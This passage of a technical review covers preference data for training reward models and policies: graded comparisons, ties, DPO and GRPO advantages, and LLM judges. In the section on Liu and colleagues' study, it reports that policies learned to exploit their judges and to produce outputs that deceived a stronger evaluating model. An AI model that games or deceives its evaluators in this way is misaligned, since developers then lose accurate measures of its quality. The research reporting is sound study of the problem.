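Few datasets allow a fair test of graded comparisons against single-response scores, because the two kinds of feedback usually cover different responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* has both kinds for the same responses. Annotators scored two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then compared them on the six-point scale described earlier. They saw both responses throughout, so the scores weren't fully independent of the comparison.

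The two kinds of feedback mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the graded comparison. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, the combined comparison favored one of them 45.5% of the time.

The team trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B. The model trained only on helpfulness scores achieved 93.0% on RewardBench. The table shows the results of training on the comparisons, starting either from scratch or from the model trained on scores.

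| Loss for the comparisons | Comparisons only | Scores, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Scores and comparisons gave similar results once the loss took preference strength into account (93.0% and 92.7%). Training on scores and then on comparisons gave 93.7%, and extrapolating the change in the model's weights raised this to 94.1%. As a check, the team replaced the comparisons in the second stage with pairs derived from the scores. This gave 92.9%, so the gain seems to come from the comparisons and not just from training twice.

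These differences are small, and for each result the team reported the best RewardBench score from up to four saved versions of the model. When they released HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025, Wang and colleagues said RewardBench was no longer relevant for the best reward models, because top scores exceeded 95% and the format of some mathematics answers revealed which was correct.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on new data. The closest later test, by Afsharrad and colleagues, used the same comparisons with smaller models. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in 7 of their 12 combinations, which is little better than chance. They did not try combining comparisons with scores.

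*HelpSteer2-Preference* also trained policies directly on the comparisons with DPO. Using preference strength hardly mattered, as the ordinary, margin and scaled versions all won between 52.6% and 52.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user requests. Ordinary DPO won only 47.7% when the pairs were made from the helpfulness scores. For DPO, asking annotators to compare the responses helped more than using the strength of their preferences.

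*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies the ordered levels to individual responses instead of to the comparison between them, to capture absolute as well as relative quality. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating, and training raises the probability that the chosen response is rated higher than the rejected one. Adding labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to guide the ratings improved average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points.

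### Can annotators report strength reliably?

Annotators often disagree about how strong a preference is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, their agreement was 0.49 on a measure that penalizes large disagreements most, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping only the three most similar ratings for each pair, and dropping pairs whose ratings still differed widely, raised agreement to 0.84, though selecting similar ratings is bound to do that. The filtering did seem to help the reward model, which was 93.7% accurate with it and 92.3% without it.

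Some of this disagreement may come from annotators using the scale differently. With the scaled loss, someone who calls every winner "much better" has three times the influence of someone who calls every winner "slightly better", even if the two feel the same about the responses. An ordinal model with one set of thresholds for everyone has a similar problem. Separate thresholds for each annotator would help, but estimating them takes many labels from each person.

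Labelers can compare the strengths of two preferences instead of rating each one on a scale. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), a labeler looks at two preferences, such as A over B and C over D, and says which is stronger. The training loss then uses the reward model's current margin on the weaker preference to set the margin for the stronger one. The labeler has to make an extra judgment, which may be a hard forced choice if the two preferences are about equally strong.

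Kaufmann and colleagues try to infer strength from information that developers may already have, such as how long an annotator took. People tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference, but some people are faster than others, and long responses take longer to read. ResponseRank therefore compares times only within similar groups:

1. **Group the comparisons.** For example, each group may contain one annotator's comparisons of responses of similar length.
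2. **Rank them by speed.** The fastest answer in a group counts as the strongest preference.
3. **Add a zero.** An artificial item with a fixed margin of zero goes at the bottom of each ranking.
4. **Fit the rewards.** Training makes the observed ranking as likely as possible. Stronger preferences should get larger margins, and every winner should end up above zero.

Only the order within each group matters, so a slow annotator's preferences don't all look weak. For a group with a single comparison, the method is the same as ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

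With simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the data to match the ordinary method. It did less well on the real annotations in MultiPref, where response times didn't help, perhaps because they included the time annotators spent writing explanations. Using the annotators' own "slight" and "clear" ratings raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Ranking pairs by how much each pair's four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points.

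The last result is promising, but that version didn't group the comparisons by annotator or anything else, so it doesn't support comparing strength only within similar groups. The method also needs several annotators per pair. And agreement measures how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it, so four people who all find A slightly better are in perfect agreement. Liu and colleagues' theory calls for agreement rather than strength, so a developer could also use the vote share directly as a soft label. Comparing the two methods would show whether the ranking step adds anything.

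### Weak preferences that should have been ties

Better strength labels don't help if the scale has no midpoint and the judge sees no difference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal ratings and make annotators look for small differences. Annotators who found two responses equal in every other respect were instructed to choose the shorter one. Some annotators chose a winner, as required, but then wrote in their explanations that the responses were equal.

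Such a rule turns ties into slight preferences for brevity. If every judge finds two responses equal and follows the rule, the ordinary loss keeps widening the margin in favor of the shorter response. The scaled loss does the same, but with a third of the weight it gives a "much better" label. With the thresholds in the five-level example, the ordinal loss is lowest when the shorter response is 1.5 points ahead, halfway between the two thresholds for "slightly better". If the judges could call a tie, the ordinal loss would be lowest when the two responses had equal scores.

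## What the policy learns from forced choices and ties

A rule that the shorter of two equal responses wins, like the one in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, can make a policy favor brevity far more strongly than any annotator did. If each response wins half the time instead, equal pairs can weaken a policy's preference for a particular length or tone.

### From vote shares to the policy's odds

Let p be the chance that a judge picks answer A over answer B. As with a reward model, the average loss over many labels is lowest at a margin of log(p/(1 − p)). In DPO, that margin is β times the logarithm of the change in the policy's odds, meaning its probability of writing A divided by its probability of writing B. For the ideal policy, this gives

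new odds = old odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that reinforcement learning leads to the same odds if judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and training is perfect.

Suppose A and B are equally good, but A is longer. The table shows how much the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A.

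| Share of judges who pick the longer answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 52% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 58 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 5.4 | 4,800 |

If judges choose between two answers by flipping fair coins, training doesn't change the policy's odds of writing one over the other. If 70% of judges pick the longer answer and β is 0.1, the odds of writing the longer one grow about 4,800-fold. A starting model that wrote the two equally often would then write the shorter one about once in 4,800 times, although 30% of the judges picked it. At β = 1, it would write the longer answer 70% of the time, matching the judges' choices. Values of β below 1 exaggerate the majority, so at 0.1 even a 52% share more than doubles the odds.

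### Why real training misses the optimum

Real policies don't follow this formula closely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured how often four well-known tuned models assigned a higher probability to the response people preferred. The models did so on only 40% to 54% of pairs, 19 to 59 percentage points below what the formula predicts for typical values of β. Poor generalization may explain part of the gap, since the formula assumes perfect training on people's true vote shares for those same pairs.

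Another part of the explanation is that the DPO loss can fall a long way without reversing the starting model's ranking. Suppose the starting model makes the rejected response e^20 times as likely as the chosen one, which can easily happen when the chosen one is longer. With β at 0.1, raising the margin from 0 to 1 cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.31 but changes the odds by a factor of only e^10, so the rejected response is still about 22,000 times as likely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that DPO rarely reversed such rankings in practice.

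Training can also make margins too large. Most datasets have one label per pair, so the loss is computed as if p were 1, and the best margin for that pair alone is infinite. In the translation experiments with tied pairs described earlier, Chen and colleagues used each policy's margins to classify new pairs as wins or ties. At β = 0.1, this method identified 33% of the ties for the policy trained only on clear pairs and 72% for the policy trained on ties with the Rao–Kupper loss. However, accuracy on clear pairs was lower for the policy trained on ties (75% instead of 87%).

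The 4,800-fold figure is therefore not a forecast, but training still biases the policy towards longer answers, because the judges' preference for length pushes it the same way on every pair. At the start of training, a 70/30 split in favor of the longer answer pushes the margin towards that answer with an average strength of 0.20, compared with 0.50 when every judge prefers it.

### How a policy comes to value style

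Judges can also unintentionally teach a policy to value style, because good responses often differ from bad ones in length or tone as well as in quality. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this in a simplified policy that adds up weighted features of each response. Some features determine quality and others only correlate with it.

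With one feature of each kind, scaled so that the average squared difference between two responses is 1, and with small margins, their result simplifies to:

style weight = (2/β) × (μ_s − ρμ_q) / (1 − ρ²)

Here, if length is the style feature, μ_s is how much longer the chosen response is on average, μ_q is how much better it is on average, and ρ is the correlation between the two differences. The weight is zero if the chosen responses are only as much longer as their quality explains, and positive if they are longer than that.

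Moya and colleagues conclude that policies will generally learn some style weight, even from unlimited data. But if judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and respond only to quality, μ_s equals ρμ_q and the style weight is zero. Accurate judges therefore don't have to create a style bias, provided the policy has enough data and training to tell quality and style apart.

Judges who break ties by length create a preference for length, because they raise the chosen responses' average advantage in length (μ_s) without raising their average advantage in quality (μ_q). Suppose the correlation between quality and length (ρ) is 0.5 and μ_q is 0.4, so quality accounts for a length advantage of 0.2. If tie-breaking raises μ_s to 0.3, each unit of length adds 0.27 to the margin and each unit of quality adds 0.67. The policy will then prefer a worse response if it is more than 2.5 units longer for each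 unit of quality it lacks.

Collecting more labels of the same kind won't fix this, since the formula doesn't depend on the number of labels. In one of the team's tests, a small neural network learned from pairs in which style usually correlated with quality. On new pairs with the correlation reversed, it was right about 25% of the time, whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

### Using ties to reduce a style preference

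Tie training, the remedy that Moya and colleagues propose, has three steps:

1. **Find equal pairs.** The two responses should be equally good but differ in style.
2. **Balance the labels.** Pick each winner at random, or include the pair twice with opposite winners.
3. **Mix them in.** Add these pairs to the ordinary ones and train with the usual loss.

On average, balanced labels have the same effect as the half-and-half labels described earlier. If m is the policy's margin on a tied pair, the loss and its slope are:

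loss = −½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

slope = ½ tanh(m/2)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero, so training pushes larger margins back towards zero more strongly. Tie training applies half-and-half labels to deliberately chosen pairs. The two responses in each pair don't differ in quality, so the simplified policy can reduce the margin only by reducing its weight on style.

How far the style weight falls depends on how many ties the developer adds and how much their styles differ. Let t be the share of ties in the training data, and let k be the average squared style difference in the ties divided by the same figure for ordinary pairs. If style differences are equally large in every direction, the remaining weight is at most this fraction of the original:

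(1 − t) / (1 − t + tk)

With 10% ties, up to 90% of the weight may remain when k = 1, and up to 64% when k = 5. With 25% ties and k = 5, the limit is 38%.

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* tested tie training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model that had to recommend one of two hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. In the training data, the better hotel almost always scored higher on irrelevant details too, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby. The table shows accuracy when the test data kept, removed or reversed that correlation, and it includes results for a version with less useful ties.

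| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties with small style differences | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties with large style differences | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both sets of ties were the same size, so the gain doesn't come just from having more data. If the three tests are equally hard, a model that ignored the irrelevant details should score about the same on all of them. The best model's scores differ by up to 10 points, so it may still rely on those details somewhat. In the neural network test, making ties a quarter of the data raised accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25% to 70%.

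These tests used artificial data in which the team knew which details mattered. With real responses, a developer has to rely on judges to find equal pairs, so training on ties can reduce a policy's reliance only on features that don't sway those judges. If careful judges still mistake confidence for accuracy, they will rate a confident wrong answer equal to a hesitant right one, and training on that tie will make the policy give less weight to accuracy.

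Asking those judges to pick a winner anyway could be worse. If style affects their choices even slightly, the more stylish response will win more than half of the near-equal pairs, which can strengthen the bias the developer wants to remove.

Training on ties can undo a style preference that the policy learned from the comparisons, but not one it had before, because a margin of zero only preserves the starting model's odds. If that model already writes the longer answer nine times out of ten, training on balanced ties will keep the policy at that rate.

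*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a more aggressive approach: labeling every tie against the style bias instead of at random. If the chosen responses are usually longer, the shorter response wins every tie, and the ties get just enough weight to bring the average difference in length to zero. This requires the developer to know which style to counteract, whereas random labels also work on features that nobody has identified. According to the paper, canceling the average difference doesn't remove the effect of a correlation between style and accuracy, so the method depends on limiting how far training goes.

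### Choosing which ties to train on

A tie has no effect if the policy already has a margin of zero on it, so a developer with a limited budget should look for ties with large margins. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Selective Tie Learning* that, for the simplified policy and under assumptions about how style varies, this rule is the best on average among those that use only the margins. Finding the margins takes little compute, since the developer only has to run the policy and the starting model on each response.

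In the emoji task, the safer of two responses was always better, and in the training data it usually had more emojis too. The team made its ties by changing the style of preferred responses, for example by deleting all their emojis. The table shows accuracy under reversed correlations after training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 500 ties.

| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
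|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. On emojis, it took 500.

This rule could backfire when real judges call the ties. In these experiments, a large margin on a tie had to come from style, because the team had built the two responses to be equally good. With real judges, a large margin may also reflect a difference in quality that the judge missed. Training on the ties with the largest margins would then select the judge's mistakes and teach the policy to ignore real differences in quality. A developer could have a more careful judge recheck the selected ties before training on them.

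### Ranking a group of responses

Many developers now use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a judge or reward model gives each one a reward. Training then makes a response more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the judge compares responses instead of scoring them, a response's reward can be its win rate against the rest of the group. Suppose a policy writes four equally good answers about storing rice, and the judge has to pick a winner in each of the six pairs. If the choices contain no cycles, the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The table shows the advantages produced by these win rates and by other kinds of feedback.

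| Feedback on four answers | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choices, no cycles | 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Every pair tied, each tie worth half a win | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Scores that are nearly equal | 7.1, 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Scores that are far apart | 9, 2, 2, 2 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| The nearly equal scores, rounded | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

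Forced choices give four equally good answers the same advantages as four answers that range from excellent to dangerous. Even if the judge's choices form a cycle, six wins can't be divided equally among four answers, so some advantages are always nonzero. The same is true of any group with an even number of answers. If the judge chooses at random, these advantages mostly add noise. If the judge always prefers the longer answer, the longest one gets +1.34 every time. The pressure toward length doesn't stop even when the policy writes only long answers, because one of them is still the longest.

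Separate scores cause the same problem when they are close but not equal, because dividing by a small standard deviation turns a gap of 0.1 into a large advantage. With only two responses, the higher score gets +1 and the lower one −1, whether the scores are 7.1 and 7.0 or 9 and 2, so the policy learns from graded scores as if they were forced choices. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) both point out that GRPO uses only the order of the rewards with two responses.

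Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Pref-GRPO* that reward models used to train image generators gave similar images almost the same score, and that GRPO magnified the small gaps into inflated advantages, which they call "illusory". As training went on, the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. The team replaced the scores with win rates from a model that compares two images at a time, and reports that training became more stable and results on their own benchmark improved by 5.84%.

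Wang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to win rates being more spread out than scores. But dividing by the standard deviation gives both kinds of reward the same spread, so something else must also contribute. The comparisons may have put the images in a better order. Win rates also limit how far one image can stand out. In a group of eight, the top image's normalized reward can reach 2.65 with scores, but only 1.53 with forced choices that contain no cycles.

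The win-rate formula doesn't allow for ties, so eight nearly identical images would still get win rates from 0 to 1. The illusory advantage would then come from forced choices instead of tiny differences in score. Counting a tie as half a win for each image would avoid this if the comparison model recognized ties reliably.

A developer who uses scores can also divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts instead of one group. If the batch's standard deviation is 1.5, scores of 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.0 get advantages of only +0.05 and −0.02. This wouldn't help with forced choices, because equal answers have widely spread win rates before any division.

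Magnified differences don't always ruin training. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend items, with rewards based on how many of up to 40 people had named each item. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can give an item that one person named the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. In one run, the policy drifted uncontrollably after about 850 steps. But another model trained normally once the team also controlled the length of its recommendation lists, and the division helped. The paper therefore treats the 40-fold magnification as a worst case.

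### When there are too many ties

When ties are allowed, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer ties, and the computation used to write those answers is wasted. Such groups are common when a program marks answers right or wrong. If a policy gets a problem right 90% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will be right 43% of the time. If it gets the problem right 99% of the time, all eight will be right 92% of the time.

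The average size of the advantages also shrinks as success rates approach 0% or 100%. It is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is now the success rate. At 90% it is 60% of its maximum, and at 99% it is 20%. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that if groups of users have different success rates, the groups with rates near 50% will dominate training. To correct this, the paper compares each response's reward with past rewards for the same group of users.

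Skipping tied groups saves computation but exaggerates the advantages in the remaining groups. If a policy answers a question correctly 99% of the time, a group of eight answers that are not all right usually has seven right and one wrong. Each right answer then gets an advantage of 0.38, but using the policy's true success rate instead of the group's would give 0.10. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that in groups with mixed results, GRPO overestimates the advantage of right answers to very easy questions. Discarding ties between two responses can similarly exaggerate a reward model's margins.

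Tied scores from a judge may hide real differences between responses, as GPT-5's direct comparisons of tied responses showed. If a judge gives 80% of the responses to a prompt a score of 7 and the rest an 8, all the scores in a group of four will tie 41% of the time. In groups of eight, this falls to 17%, but if only one of the eight responses gets an 8, its advantage is 2.65. Coarse scores therefore leave some groups with no signal and give others a very strong one, perhaps for a difference that would disappear if the judge scored the responses again.

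A developer should therefore want ties only where the judge can't find a reliable difference. One approach is to score every response first, then directly compare those with equal scores and allow ties in that comparison. This takes less work than comparing every pair. For eight responses, scoring takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

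### Policies trained on different judge outputs

The best test of a format is the policy it produces, but few studies train policies on different kinds of output from the same judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies with judges that scored single responses and with judges that compared pairs. They mainly asked whether judges should reason before answering. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the judges' training labels and evaluated the finished policies. Most of the experiments used scores, because comparing every pair of responses in a group takes much more computation.

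After training, the judges that reasoned agreed with the stronger model only slightly more than those that didn't, but they produced very different policies. Policies trained with judges that didn't reason learned to exploit them, so their rewards kept rising while the stronger model's ratings of them kept falling. Policies trained with reasoning judges also scored highly with the stronger model, largely because they learned to produce outputs that deceived it. One small policy won about 90% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark this way. Reasoning had the same advantage when the judges compared pairs.

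Neither format made the judges safe to optimize against, and a judge's agreement with reference labels didn't predict how well it would train a policy. Liu and colleagues used probability-weighted mean scores to get a finer signal. These scores hardly ever tie exactly, so GRPO would produce full-sized advantages even in groups whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point. This may have made the judges easier to exploit. Training another policy on the same scores after rounding would test this.

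In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) labeled the same pairs in three ways, using a judge's printed verdicts, human preferences, and a small classifier that reads the same judge's internal activations. The classifier was trained on a limited number of human labels. They then trained a small policy on each set of labels with DPO. The table shows how often each policy agreed with human preferences on new pairs.

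| Benchmark | Policy size (parameters) | Trained on verdicts | Trained on internal signals | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 1.5 billion | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar | 3 billion | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1.5 billion | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (another judge) | 1.5 billion | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | 3 billion | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

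The difference is largest on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse response is written to look better. The judge's verdicts there were right only 53% of the time, and the smaller policy trained on them did no better than chance. Training the policy on internal signals instead closed about 90% of the gap between training on verdicts and training on human labels.

However, a rule that always prefers the shorter response is right 79.9% of the time on LLMBar, slightly better than the policies that learned from internal signals. The classifier may have taught the policies mainly that shorter responses win on this benchmark. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features, a version of the classifier was still right 61% of the time, so it detects something besides these features, but less than the table suggests.

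They describe RewardBench 2 as less affected by surface features, but in their own figures length alone predicts the preferred response 96% of the time, about as often as the policies trained on human labels chose it. A fairer test of all these policies would use new pairs in which the better response is longer as often as it is shorter.

The results on RewardBench 2 still suggest that policies can average out a judge's mistakes. The 50 judges in the study were right on this benchmark only 68% of the time on average, even after combining both orders. Yet policies trained on two judges' verdicts were right more than 90% of the time. Unless those two judges were much better than average, many of their mistakes must have canceled out in training. On LLMBar, the judges' mistakes mostly favored the response that looked better, so they would not have canceled out.

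The internal signals were no better than the judges' own scores on two other tasks, in which judges scored one response at a time. This fits the idea that the signals help mainly when a judge sees two responses and picks the one that looks better.
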